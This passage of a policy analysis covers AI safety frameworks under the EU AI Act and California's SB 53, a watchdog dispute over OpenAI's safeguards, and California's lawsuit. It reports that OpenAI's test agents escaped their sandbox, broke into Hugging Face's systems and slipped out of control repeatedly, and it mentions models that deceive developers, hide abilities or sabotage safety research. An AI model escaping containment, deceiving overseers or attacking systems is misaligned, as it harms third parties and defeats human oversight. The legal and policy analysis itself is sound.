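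The European Union specifies more of what a framework must contain. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, with additional duties for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in the most capable group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

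A company that signs the safety chapter must write a framework, carry it out and give it to the EU's AI Office. It must also assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

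Companies sign the Code one by one. The European Commission's list from August 2025 included more than two dozen, most of them small.

| Response by August 2025 | Developers |
| --- | --- |
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

xAI said the rest of the Code would harm innovation and objected especially to the copyright chapter. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it has to show in some other way that it does so. Because each company had to decide under its own name, Meta couldn't refuse quietly, and xAI couldn't let people assume that it had accepted everything.

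IBM and Mistral signed the Code, although neither had published the full framework it promised in Seoul. The Code may not change what the public can see, because it requires a company to give its framework to the AI Office but to publish only a summary, and only where necessary.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came about five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, though the company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that threshold.

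The Midas Project, the watchdog that had tracked the Seoul signatories, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). When a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for extra safeguards against the model deceiving its developers, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before release.

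OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in testing, and that its internal safety group agreed.

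The dispute is partly about what the framework required and partly about what the model could do. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and uses substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already ranked first in the world on benchmarks that test whether models can complete tasks alone. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, though a high benchmark score doesn't prove that a model can work unsupervised for days.

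On the first point, OpenAI's position is weaker. It wrote the framework, it could have corrected the wording at any time, and it published its narrower reading in the same release that relied on that reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Calvin knows the law well but isn't neutral, because the California Legislature lists Encode as one of the bill's sponsors.

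In contract cases, courts often read an unclear clause against the party that drafted it. If they did the same with safety frameworks, companies would have a reason to write clearly. If they instead gave the company the benefit of the doubt, a company could protect itself against SB 53 by writing its framework vaguely. No court has yet decided which approach applies.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. He summarized the requirement as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by amending the framework before the release and publishing its reasons.

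The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. When the allegation came up again in late July, the office still hadn't announced a ruling or penalty. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Johnston thought OpenAI had lost its best excuse, because the models behind the July break-in at Hugging Face had operated by themselves for days and so "clearly" had long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the safeguards were.

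That is a strong question about the newer models, but it doesn't settle the original complaint, which was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a different and less capable model. OpenAI had promised to halt development at its "Critical" threshold. It didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about whether the newer models had reached that threshold, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish what it learned. Johnston thought the models had reached it on a plain reading, but conceded that the definition left room for dispute.

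In February Nolan described OpenAI's commitments as legally binding, and in July described its framework as voluntary. Both descriptions are partly true, because OpenAI can choose most of what its framework promises, but SB 53 requires it to have a framework and follow it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of its control and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

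OpenAI apparently didn't have to report its models' sandbox escape under SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's text is slightly broader than this summary. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability, so the exclusion might not apply. But officials would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased.

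State officials used their older powers. In August, a group of state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter demanding that it preserve its records (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, then sued on 16 November.

The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It also relies on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights the whole community shares, such as health and safety. The state wants civil penalties and a court order that would make OpenAI stop the dangerous conduct and fix its effects.

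The first claim centers on OpenAI's own safety promises. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly told users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state calls these statements misleading. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing when it had evidence that its safeguards weren't good enough.

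The complaint's opening pages don't identify those policies, and its title page cites the two older laws but not SB 53. The state can still bring in other laws through the Unfair Competition Law, because a breach of almost any statute can count as an "unlawful" practice. The older laws probably also suit the case better, because a nuisance claim doesn't depend on the wording of OpenAI's framework, and a judge can order a company to stop creating a nuisance regardless of what it promised.

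California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations. But the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over evidence, which none of the groups that have graded safety frameworks can do.

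OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the major labs have found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the state on safety standards "for the entire industry".

Pusateri describes the problem as industry-wide, while the state attributes it to one company. Pusateri's framing is unlikely to succeed as a legal defence, because a company isn't excused when its rivals are also to blame. In California's best-known recent nuisance case, over lead paint, the trial court held three manufacturers jointly responsible for a clean-up fund, so each could have had to pay the others' shares.

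It is stronger as a complaint about fairness. KQED notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI doesn't mean they have had none. If the state sues mainly the companies that disclose failures, others may disclose less. Requiring every developer to report such failures would reduce that problem, because developers could then be penalized for staying silent.

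### Specific, vague and group statements

Consumer-protection law applies to AI companies without a special rule for AI. If a company says something about its business that is likely to deceive the public, California can sue. The Attorney General doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that any particular customer relied on the statement.

The main limit is what American courts call puffery, a boast so vague that no reasonable customer would treat it as a fact. A court can check whether a company monitors every test but not whether it is "deeply committed to safety". The table applies this distinction to five invented statements by Company A.

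| Company A's statement | How a court would probably treat it |
| --- | --- |
| "We monitor every test of our models around the clock." | A factual claim, and deceptive if untrue |
| "We will have an outside auditor by June." | A promise, and deceptive if Company A never meant to keep it |
| "We take safety extremely seriously." | Puffery |
| "The industry is committed to safe AI." | Puffery, and not clearly about Company A |
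| "Each signatory, including Company A, has an outside auditor." | A factual claim about Company A, despite the joint wording |

The last two statements differ in the same way that a collective pledge differs from a joint text with individual duties. Signing with others doesn't protect a company if the text contains a specific claim about each signatory. But individual companies do the monitoring, not the industry as a whole, so it would be hard to prove that a statement about "the industry" misled anyone about Company A.

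A promise about the future is harder to use against a company than a claim about the present, because breaking a promise doesn't prove that it was a lie. The state could use OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power, for example, only with evidence that OpenAI didn't intend to keep it when it made the announcement, or that it later misled people about how much it had provided. California's current complaint mostly avoids this difficulty because it concerns what OpenAI said it was already doing.

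A company might also argue that a blog post about safety isn't advertising. The California Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had responded to criticism of the factories that made its shoes by issuing press releases and letters about working conditions there. The court ruled that these could count as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. The parties settled before any court decided whether the claims were false.

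The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the total can be large because courts can count violations one by one. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, largely by counting individual brochures and other communications. At the full rate, 400 violations of the Unfair Competition Law cost $1 million, the same as the maximum for one violation of SB 53. A company with hundreds of millions of users may therefore face larger penalties under the Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53.

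Florida, like California, is using consumer law this way. In June 2026, its Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, in a complaint that also relies on the company's public statements. Barmann reports that Florida accuses OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe.

### Whether companies will promise less

If a company can be punished for breaking a promise, its lawyers will want it to make fewer promises. This risk is particularly high under SB 53 because companies write the promises they are held to. There is already some evidence that companies are protecting themselves, though it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the law.

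Some companies have written documents specially for regulators. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, that covers weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage, loss of control and the security of its models. Anthropic says much of the framework grew out of practices in the policy. In the policy, it says it will use "separate documents" where the law requires something more or different.

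Anthropic may have separated its compliance document from its Responsible Scaling Policy for ordinary reasons, since several governments want overlapping but different information, and a single policy written to satisfy them all would be hard to read. But the separation matters if SB 53's duty to comply covers only the compliance document. Anthropic's duty to delay a highly capable model while the company has a clear lead is in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Unless the compliance document repeats that duty or adopts it by reference, Anthropic could argue that breaking it wouldn't violate SB 53.

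OpenAI's case is more troubling, because its compliance document leaves out the duty to halt development of a Critical model. To enforce that duty, a prosecutor would have to argue that the promise still binds the company, and could point out that OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

Some laws still apply to a promise after a company moves it to another document. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, and the Unfair Competition Law applies too. If Anthropic claimed to be following its Responsible Scaling Policy when it wasn't, the state could act without showing that the policy was the company's official framework.

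Companies have also loosened their promises, as Zhu and the Future of Life Institute found, but they began before SB 53 could have prompted them to. Anthropic loosened its testing schedule in 2024, and Meta narrowed its framework six months before Newsom signed the bill. Anthropic also didn't give the risk of fines as a main reason for rewriting its policy in 2026.

The fine is also too small to be a likely main cause. Losing months of sales by pausing a model would give a company a much stronger reason to drop its promise than a possible $1 million penalty. Lawsuits like California's could change this calculation because they can cost far more and lead to a court order. Any effect of the November suit on what companies promise will take time to appear.

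Smaller promises may not make the public less safe. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. If Company A promises eight weeks of testing and does two, cutting the promise to two makes nobody less safe and gives customers better information. But the cut does make the public less safe if the old promise would have made Company A test for longer than it wanted to. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

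Lawmakers can limit the problem by setting a minimum that companies can't rewrite. Europe's list of four dangers partly does this. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to go further by requiring developers to monitor new models during training and testing and to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout. California now accuses OpenAI of neglecting similar precautions.

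Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, who would struggle to pay for compliance. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom in 2025 that large companies can absorb costs that "early-stage teams often cannot." Keeping the $500 million revenue threshold would exempt most of those teams, but it would also exempt any small developer that trains a dangerous model. Companies above the threshold would all owe the same minimum, whatever they had promised, so the one with the strictest framework would no longer be the easiest to prosecute.
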